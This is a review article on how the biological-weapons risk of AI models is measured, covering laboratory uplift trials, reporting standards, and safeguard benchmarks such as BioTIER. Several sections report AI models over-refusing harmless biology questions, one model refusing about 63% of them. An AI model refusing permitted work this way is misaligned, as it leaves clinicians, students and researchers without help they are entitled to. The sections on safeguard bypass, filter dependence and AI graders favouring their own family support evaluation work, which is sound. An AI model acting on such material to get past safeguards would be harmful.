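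The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with all known AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start, the latest of these were the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial came close to measuring capability alone. The organisers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

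The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On its own, this result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

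Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out uplift.

Their other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The organisers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Pooling the evidence across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably more informative than the main result because it uses far more of the data, but they chose the analysis after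 the trial, so it deserves less trust.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, funded the trial. Neither had authority over the design, according to Hong and colleagues, but each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The Forum therefore had a say in whether evidence about its members' products was published. Nothing suggests that it changed the findings, but its role is a good reason to want a second trial with other funding.

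Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller study with an earlier model, OpenAI's o1 (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). It recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly gave five of them the model as well as the internet. Over three days, each had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, but with so few people the approximate 95% interval runs from −16 to +73.

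After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but it reports only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the study can't show how far beginners would get without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail where people succeed and fail. They want organisers to split a task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, including those who failed the previous one. This is a good idea because it would let a trial estimate the chance of completing each segment separately. In Active Site's trial, anyone who failed at cell culture never reached the virus task, so they contributed no evidence about it.

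Their advice on task difficulty is less convincing. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, since a task that everyone can finish leaves no room for uplift. Active Site's core sequence met that requirement, but almost nobody in the AI group finished it either, so the trial's main outcome provided little information.

The usual explanation for why the models did not help more is that text can't supply hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, which is consistent with this. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had also given a lot of bad advice. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces and a method of joining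 them, which requires a computer but no manual skill.

Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) based on the original count. The higher figure may slightly overstate how well beginners would do, because those who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with.

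A model that gives correct advice could produce much more uplift if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, but better advice would change little if the only problem was poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect. The two laboratory trials can't confirm this because neither tested a 2026 model.

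### From scores to a decision

Even a well-run trial needs a rule for turning its scores into a decision, and a careless rule can be impossible to apply. Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Epoch AI noticed that the group with only internet access scored 25%, and that the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold gain, which would mean a score of 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could go that high.

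Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the firm Nemesys Insights, propose "threshold exceedance criteria" that evaluators fix before they collect data. The first group of criteria defines who counts as a non-expert. In biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a biology degree. The second group defines the threat by the stages a plan must cover and a minimum scale of 100 casualties. The third sets how large an effect must be to count.

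To test the criteria, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people write attack plans, 139 of them in biology. Some used only the internet, some used a language model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. This design separates what the researchers call generative uplift, help in writing a plan from nothing, from revisionist uplift, help in improving one. Experts who did not know whether the writer had used the model then scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

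Uplift is "material" if at least one of these scores passes two tests in both comparisons. For a score with range $R$, the rule is

$$p_{\text{gen}},\ p_{\text{rev}} < \frac{0.05}{K} \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_{\text{gen}},\ \Delta_{\text{rev}} \geq 0.1R,$$

where each $p$ is the p-value of a comparison, each $\Delta$ is the average gain from using the model, and $K$ is the number of comparisons. Dividing by $K$ guards against false alarms, since anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a "significant" one by luck. The second condition screens out gains that are real but tiny. For an overall finding of uplift, the model must also give expert-level instructions often enough, give technical instructions in most cases, and produce plans whose estimated chance of success exceeds a figure based on past attacks.

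The unnamed pre-release model showed no material uplift in biology. Experts rated its instructions as expert-level in 19% of the biology plans, enough to meet that criterion for uplift, but they put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7%, below the threshold. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The developer then trained the model against the kinds of help the study had identified, updated its filters and tested again until the model fell below the thresholds.

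Fixing the rule in advance is an improvement because it stops a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the result. But the rule is lenient. It requires uplift in both comparisons, though an attacker needs only one kind of help. It also measures gains in percentage points, so a model that raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2% to 8% would quadruple the risk and still fall short of the required 10-point gain.

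The rule's most serious weakness is that it requires proof of uplift. A trial with very few people will almost never reach statistical significance, so a developer could get its model passed by keeping the trial small. In the invented trial with 80 people per group, the apparent doubling would not count. A standard based on these criteria would need to set a minimum sample size or require the developer to show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold.

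The plans also stayed on paper, so the experts' estimates of their chances are only projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### What does a high benchmark score show?

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that focuses on the gap between the field's measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who spent years on biodefence work for the US government. The trials show that this gap can be wide. Active Site's organisers chose their models partly for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models made no detectable difference to whether beginners finished the core tasks.

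One explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Active Site supplied a laboratory, but a real attacker would have to get hold of one. Test scores also don't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

Some specialists think this argument overstates how much of a barrier laboratory work is. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on lab inexperience for security, since the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Active Site's trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, well above what the organisers had expected. But fewer than 7% of that group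 finished the core sequence, so the strength of the barrier depends heavily on which route the threat model assumes.

The main reply to the sceptics is that developers have to decide before better evidence exists. Epoch AI judged that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models let amateurs make biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. Unnecessary safeguards inconvenience legitimate biologists and can be loosened later, while a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe.

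Trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases, which strengthens this reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. The other trials have the same problem.

| Trial | Models tested | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's red-team study | Models from summer 2023 | 15 teams | Written attack plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
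| Romero-Severson and colleagues | OpenAI o1 | 10 people | Three-day laboratory task | First attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 generation; GPT-5 near the end | 153 people | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | Core tasks: 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Gupta and colleagues | Unnamed pre-release model | 139 people in biology | Written attack plans | No material uplift in biology |

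The reply justifies precaution, but it doesn't make a benchmark score a measure of risk. By the same reasoning, if every new model does well on the public tests, then every new model needs the strongest safeguards, because nobody can rule out danger. The tests then no longer help anyone decide which safeguards a model needs.

Regular laboratory trials would give benchmark scores a reference point. Epoch AI suggests running them perhaps every six months instead of for each release. Between trials, benchmarks with enough hard questions could show how much a new model had improved on the last one tested in a laboratory. If it did no better on those questions than the mid-2025 models, its developer could reasonably apply Active Site's result to it, with the same wide interval. The developer of a model that did much better would have to treat the amount of uplift as unknown until the next trial.

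## What should a developer have to report about its tests?

Benchmarks can track progress between laboratory trials only if readers know how each developer ran the benchmarks. Developers publish their results in model reports, also called system cards, which accompany new models and vary widely in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common list of what these reports should contain. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks.

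The standard is voluntary for developers. One of its eight authors is independent, and the others work at SecureBio, METR (which also evaluates AI models), Stanford and GovAI, which has separately made proposals for developers' reports to the EU AI Office. They started from an earlier checklist by one of them, Luca Righetti. The three lead authors each extended it separately and then merged their drafts, and 23 outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people also used a late draft to score two real model reports, so that the authors could reword criteria on which the scorers disagreed.

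### The criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving more detail. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. A developer gets credit only for information in the model report itself, not for facts that readers would have to look up in the benchmark's original paper.

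A report must link each test to a threat by describing the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the AI capability that would help. It must also give the scores that would show that the model has or lacks that capability. For full credit, it must state whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot like an expert. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. The report must also include a sample question and answer, with any hazardous details blacked out.

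Nine criteria cover how the test was built, including the number of questions, the answer format, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people grade open-ended answers, the developer must report their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If another AI model does the grading, the developer must name it and state whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's. AI graders have given higher marks to models from their own family.

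Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. To describe its elicitation, a developer must identify the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. Without these details, a reader can't tell an incapable model from a badly prompted one, or from one that refused to answer. The criteria on results require the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues expect the highest score to be as useful as the average in most cases, since a single dangerous answer can matter.

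A developer must describe its human baseline in similar detail, stating how many people took the test, their qualifications, how long they had, what they could look up and how the organisers motivated them. Bored experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and compare the model with something else, such as a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a ratchet effect, hiding a gradual rise in capability as a moving baseline does.

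The remaining criteria are about interpretation. The developer must state its conclusion, which evidence it relied on, and what results would have changed its mind. It must forecast how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. If the weights are open, it must also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead. It must disclose any notable disagreements, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release. This last requirement is particularly good because a developer can meet it in one sentence, and would have to disclose if it had allowed only two days.

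### A bare score, and what it leaves out

Suppose Developer A reports that its model scored 62% on a virology test, and Developer B reports 55% for its own. A's model looks more capable. Both companies then add the missing details, which are invented here except for the size of the test and the experts' average.

| What the reader needs | Developer A (62%) | Developer B (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test and questions | Virology Capabilities Test, 101 questions without images | Same test, all 322 questions |
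| Answer format | Choose one option | Select every correct option |
| Version of the model | Earlier version, trained not to refuse | Version released to the public |
| Refusals | None | 30 questions, all marked wrong |
| Set-up | Web search, maximum reasoning effort | No tools, default effort |
| Margin of error (95%) | ±9.5 points | ±5.4 points |
| Human comparison | None for this format | Expert average of 22.1% |
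| Score that would rule out concern | Below 30%, chosen in advance | None chosen |

Most of these differences raise A's score relative to B's, so B's model may well be the more capable of the two. B's model answered 177 of the 322 questions correctly (55%), but it refused 30, and it got 61% of those it attempted. It also had the harder format and no web access.

The margins of error come from the number of questions. For A's score the calculation is

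$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{101}} \approx 0.095.$$

The margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 11 points, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance even if everything else had matched. The human comparison applies only to B, because SecureBio's experts also had to select every correct option. If A had published only the claim, readers would not know that it had set a level for ruling out concern, or that its model had scored more than twice that level.

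### What three developers disclosed in 2025

Real reports have left out the same kinds of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to compare. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the omissions did not break any promise to follow it. The researchers had all helped to write STREAM, and they sent their findings to the companies for comment.

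Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. The reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

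OpenAI's virology result shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% in the format with one correct choice, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended select-all format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but readers had no warning that the easier format might hide an improvement.

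Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that this comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what concrete results would have reversed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recall. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have held back details of elicitation because those details could help attackers or competitors. This reason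 is weaker for the results that would have reversed a conclusion, since developers could state those without revealing any biology.

### Has reporting improved since?

In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card is more open in some ways than Anthropic's 2025 report. Anthropic now gives 95% confidence intervals for the model's virology score, which was 58%. It also published the scoring scale and each expert's rating from its red-teaming exercise. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero for usefulness.

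Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed how it runs the virology test, and gave scores from both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right. If one company's update to its test can change a score by three or four points, readers can infer very little from a gap of that size between two companies.

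Other practices would still lose points under STREAM. Anthropic refers readers to earlier system cards for details of its automated tests on known weapons. It gives the experts' average score on the virology test without repeating how many experts took it or how long they had. It also states in its summary that all the evaluations used the final version of the model, but a few pages later it attributes several scores to an earlier version with the refusals removed. The second account is probably accurate, since Anthropic explains why it used the earlier version, but readers shouldn't have to work out which account is right.

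Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its upper threshold, for novel weapons, because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of new ideas. In its summary of that decision, Anthropic didn't name a result that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Reed and colleagues had found this gap, among others, in all three reports a year earlier.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), released in May for a small open-weight coding model, gives more of the technical set-up. It lists the system prompt, sampling settings and output limit for each model tested, and also gives question counts and confidence intervals. Meta's model scored 23.8% on the virology test. Meta disclosed that it used only the 101 questions without images, so readers can tell that this score isn't comparable with Anthropic's 58%.

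### When disclosure creates its own risk

A complete report could help an attacker by naming a promising route to a weapon, describing how testers got past a model's safeguards, or drawing attention to a danger few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers calls these risks information hazards and attention hazards. It proposes three levels of disclosure, based on discussions with experts and the Forum's member companies.

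| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, the techniques used to enhance a model |
| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

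By default, the Forum says information should go to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. The tier can also depend on the test result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test had exposed an unfixed weakness that could seriously increase biorisk.

Publishing questions can also spoil a test for later models. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. It also forbids them to train on any part of its tests. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's. Reed and colleagues think that releasing one sample question carries much less risk than releasing a whole test, and the Forum also recommends publishing a sample question for each benchmark.

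STREAM and the Forum disagree most about elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only for a detailed public account, while the Forum places most of the detail in Tier 2. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted this detail to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement. It suggests publishing general facts instead, such as the number of hours spent on elicitation. That number is a poor substitute because a team can spend 200 hours on prompts that don't work.

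STREAM has a better compromise for sensitive details. The developer can leave them out without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. This keeps the details private while letting the public know that someone outside the company examined them. The statement's value depends on the reviewer's expertise and independence.

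The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, which seems too strict as a general rule. The Forum itself helped fund Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues published the trial's tasks, sample sizes and statistical methods. Because the trial used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, they could describe it in enough detail for SecureBio and RAND to reanalyse part of it later.

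Deciding what to publish is harder after a bad result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a capability should disclose more, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to withhold. Once a model has crossed a threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable way to limit hazards, but the public would then know least about the most dangerous models. This already matters because Anthropic treats its leading models as having crossed its lower biological threshold. Anthropic also says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it.

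### A well-reported test can still be a poor one

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could satisfy it with a highly flawed test if the report gave readers enough information to see the flaws.

Meta, for example, assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models, so it didn't test what happens if someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards or make it more harmful. That is a serious omission for a model with open weights. Meta stated the assumption plainly, so readers can object to the test, but they still don't know what a retrained version could do. Meta plans to examine retraining in future.

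Meta's choice of comparison is also questionable. Meta judged the release acceptable largely because its model did no better than three other open-weight models. Its tables show that all three had scored above the human experts on the virology test, so matching or trailing them is limited reassurance. McCaslin and colleagues warned about this ratchet.

Anthropic also disclosed faults in its test of whether a model can design DNA that evades synthesis screening. The automatic grader may reject some valid designs and accept others that would not work. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, but because of the grading faults, readers could learn little about real danger from that score or a better one. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

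STREAM also grades only the tests that a developer includes. A company that ran ten benchmarks and published the four most reassuring could earn full marks on each. One criterion requires it to mention other important evidence, but the company decides what is important. A checklist cannot detect false answers either, including fraud like Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning about corporate safety claims.

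The largest gap is that STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover red-teaming or controlled trials, although it offers some preliminary guidance on trials. The template that NTI and Concordia AI's working group is planning might eventually help. For now, a developer could meet every STREAM criterion for its benchmarks and disclose very little about the expert red-teaming or trial on which it based its release decision.

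## How should the safeguards around a model be tested?

A developer can release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards reliably prevent misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI publicly released three GPT-5.6 models that it treated as "High" in biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards reduced the risk enough to allow this. For models like these, the release decision depends mainly on the safeguards, because the developer already accepts that the models have dangerous capabilities.

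There is no agreed standard for how good a model's safeguards have to be. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model, the largest of the three, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI may still have been right to release the model, since refusals are only one kind of safeguard, but without a standard, outsiders can't check.

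The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes several kinds of safeguards. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data, run separate classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, or limit who gets access. The Forum recommends using several layers that fail independently, which is hard to establish by testing each layer alone. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and account monitoring misses 20%, then 2% get past both if the failures are independent, but 10% do if monitoring misses everything the filter misses. Separate tests would give the same two figures in either case, so a standard should also require testing the layers together.

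### GovAI's proposal

The most direct attempt at a standard is GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti published in June 2026. The report makes seven recommendations under four principles. Righetti also helped write STREAM.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Comparability across companies | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with the rate of wrongly refused harmless prompts. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. |
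| Accounting for the deployment environment | Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering the model. |
| Treating safeguards as dynamic | Specify how requirements tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier. Report how the developer reassesses its safeguards after new findings. |
| Preserving legitimate scientific use | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. Add other oversight where such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions. |

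The recommendation to tighten requirements within a tier would fix a weakness in thresholds. Under a single threshold, a model that has barely crossed it needs the same safeguards as one far beyond it. Leading models are already considered past the lower biological thresholds, so they may improve without facing stricter requirements until they reach the next one.

GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are not a complete way to judge safeguards. Most current evaluations test the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore lists questions an evaluator would have to answer about every layer of safeguards, and sketches how to combine the answers into composite "safeguard levels". A level would indicate whether a given deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. For instance, safeguards that stop a lone beginner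 might not stop a well-funded group with trained biologists.

If a standard averaged the test results for each layer of safeguards, a developer could offset careless identity checks with an excellent refusal score. A minimum score for each layer would prevent this, but it would be unfair to a developer that deliberately relies on one strong layer in place of another.

### What BioTIER measures

Following GovAI's first recommendation requires a shared benchmark, and SecureBio has built a candidate. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to reach consensus on it. The prompts fall into three tiers.

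| Tier | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow set of highest-risk topics, such as obtaining live dangerous pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with clear potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering | Verified researchers |
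| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to the risky topics | Everyone |

A model gets one score for the share of prompts it refuses in the first two tiers and another for the share it answers in the third. SecureBio gives the model each prompt ten times, each time as a single question without tools. Unless the developer's own filter blocks the request, three other AI models vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for. A reply that does contain it counts as an answer even if it includes a warning.

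Either score can be misleading without the other. In an invented example, Developer A's and Developer B's models each receive 10,000 questions about sensitive areas of biology, 100 of them hazardous. A's model refuses 95% of the hazardous questions and answers 75% of the harmless ones. B's model refuses 80% and answers 99%.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions answered | 5 | 20 |
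| Harmless questions refused | 2,475 | 99 |
| Share of all refusals that were of hazardous questions | 3.7% | 45% |

A looks better than B when judged by refusals but worse when judged by answers. A model that refused every question would get a perfect refusal score and be useless. A prevents 15 more hazardous answers than B but turns away 2,376 more harmless questions, or about 158 for each hazardous answer prevented. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a hazardous answer would do, which BioTIER doesn't measure because it counts a wrong or useless answer the same as an accurate one.

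The refusal score also combines two tiers that call for different policies. A model that refused all 249 top-tier prompts and answered all 149 dual-use prompts would score 63%. A model that refused every dual-use prompt but only 100 of the top-tier prompts would get the same score, and would be far more dangerous. Reporting results by risk category, as GovAI requests, would show the difference.

### Results for 52 models

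Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. Refusal scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest share.

High averages hid a gap in one theme in the top tier, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme, and it accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. A standard with only an overall pass mark would have missed this gap. Marshall and colleagues want developers to agree on a minimum definition of dangerous content, but they warn that uniform safeguards could give every model the same blind spot. They recommend revising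 the categories regularly and testing with varied attacks.

Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, but Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in its content or analysis. Developers can obtain the prompts and might train on them, so SecureBio has kept some back to detect this.

### Safeguards that change after release

A developer can change its filters without changing the model or its name. Marshall and colleagues first noticed this when they retested four models in July 2026. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports further changes in October and November.

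| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
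| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly, within 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | Steady near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May. SecureBio also traced the two autumn changes to such filters. The change to Claude Opus 5.5 was probably deliberate, since Anthropic wrote in November that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Someone who followed only the refusal score would have missed this change, even though the model was answering 50% more harmless questions than a week earlier.

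A test before release can therefore go out of date within days, as safeguards become stronger or weaker. A standard could require developers to retest on a schedule and to report any significant change to a filter. Independent testing like SecureBio's would still help catch changes that a developer didn't report or didn't notice.

### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life-sciences research, only to users it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026), the company started from GPT-5.5 and trained the new model to answer sophisticated biology questions but refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI doesn't automatically block this model's unsafe answers in real time, as it does with its flagship models.

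OpenAI's main safeguard for the model is vetting the organisations that use it. To get access, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research, has proper safety oversight and can restrict the model to approved staff. OpenAI then monitors use for signs of misuse and can narrow or revoke access.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from the ordinary GPT-5.5 more in who can use it and what it will answer than in its measured capabilities. It scored 51.2% on a set of SecureBio's virology questions, slightly below GPT-5.5's 53.7%, and 53.3% on fixing problems in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats both models as High in biological risk.

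BioTIER's usual refusal score would be the wrong measure for GPT-Rosalind, because it would count answers to dual-use questions as failures even when verified researchers are supposed to be able to ask them. For approved users, an evaluator should expect refusals on the 249 prompts in the top tier and answers to the other 293. The evaluator would also have to test the vetting and monitoring by measuring how often the company approves unsuitable applicants, how long it takes to notice misuse, and how quickly it cuts off access. OpenAI's June card gives scores for six tests of biological capability but none for these safeguards.

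The programme now has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier offers a Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday scientific work, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires separate approval. A single verdict on "GPT-Rosalind" would not describe either tier properly. OpenAI opened the programme to qualified businesses in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Vetting that works for large American drug companies may work less well for organisations that OpenAI knows little about.

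Testing several configurations can also reveal a weakness that tests of the finished product would miss. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the nonprofit's tests of one underlying model with different safeguards switched on. Every version with the full safeguards refused to help with evading synthesis screening. But when OpenAI switched off the outer filters on an early version, the model itself rarely refused, which showed that this version depended almost entirely on the filters. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without them.

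### Does caution cost too much science?

Most people who ask an AI model about biology have legitimate reasons, so excessive refusals mostly harm them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that refusing whenever in doubt could affect clinicians, frustrate students and hinder useful research. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that filters may block many legitimate scientific questions.

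Marshall and colleagues found that mistaken refusals occurred mostly at the edge of dangerous topics for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models that refused the most harmless prompts. The same claim is less convincing for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused almost 63% of the harmless prompts in late October. Only 10 of the harmless tier's 24 themes are close to the boundary, so unless those themes contain far more than their share of the prompts, the model must also have been refusing ordinary biology. Refusals near the boundary matter too, because people who develop vaccines or study outbreaks have to ask those questions.

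Developers can reduce one kind of error, answering hazardous prompts or refusing harmless ones, without increasing the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts was 28 percentage points higher in July than in May, while it answered almost as many harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5's answer rate on harmless prompts rose by 19 points, while its refusal rate on hazardous ones barely changed. Both models had plenty of room to improve, so developers may find this harder with a model that already does well on both measures.

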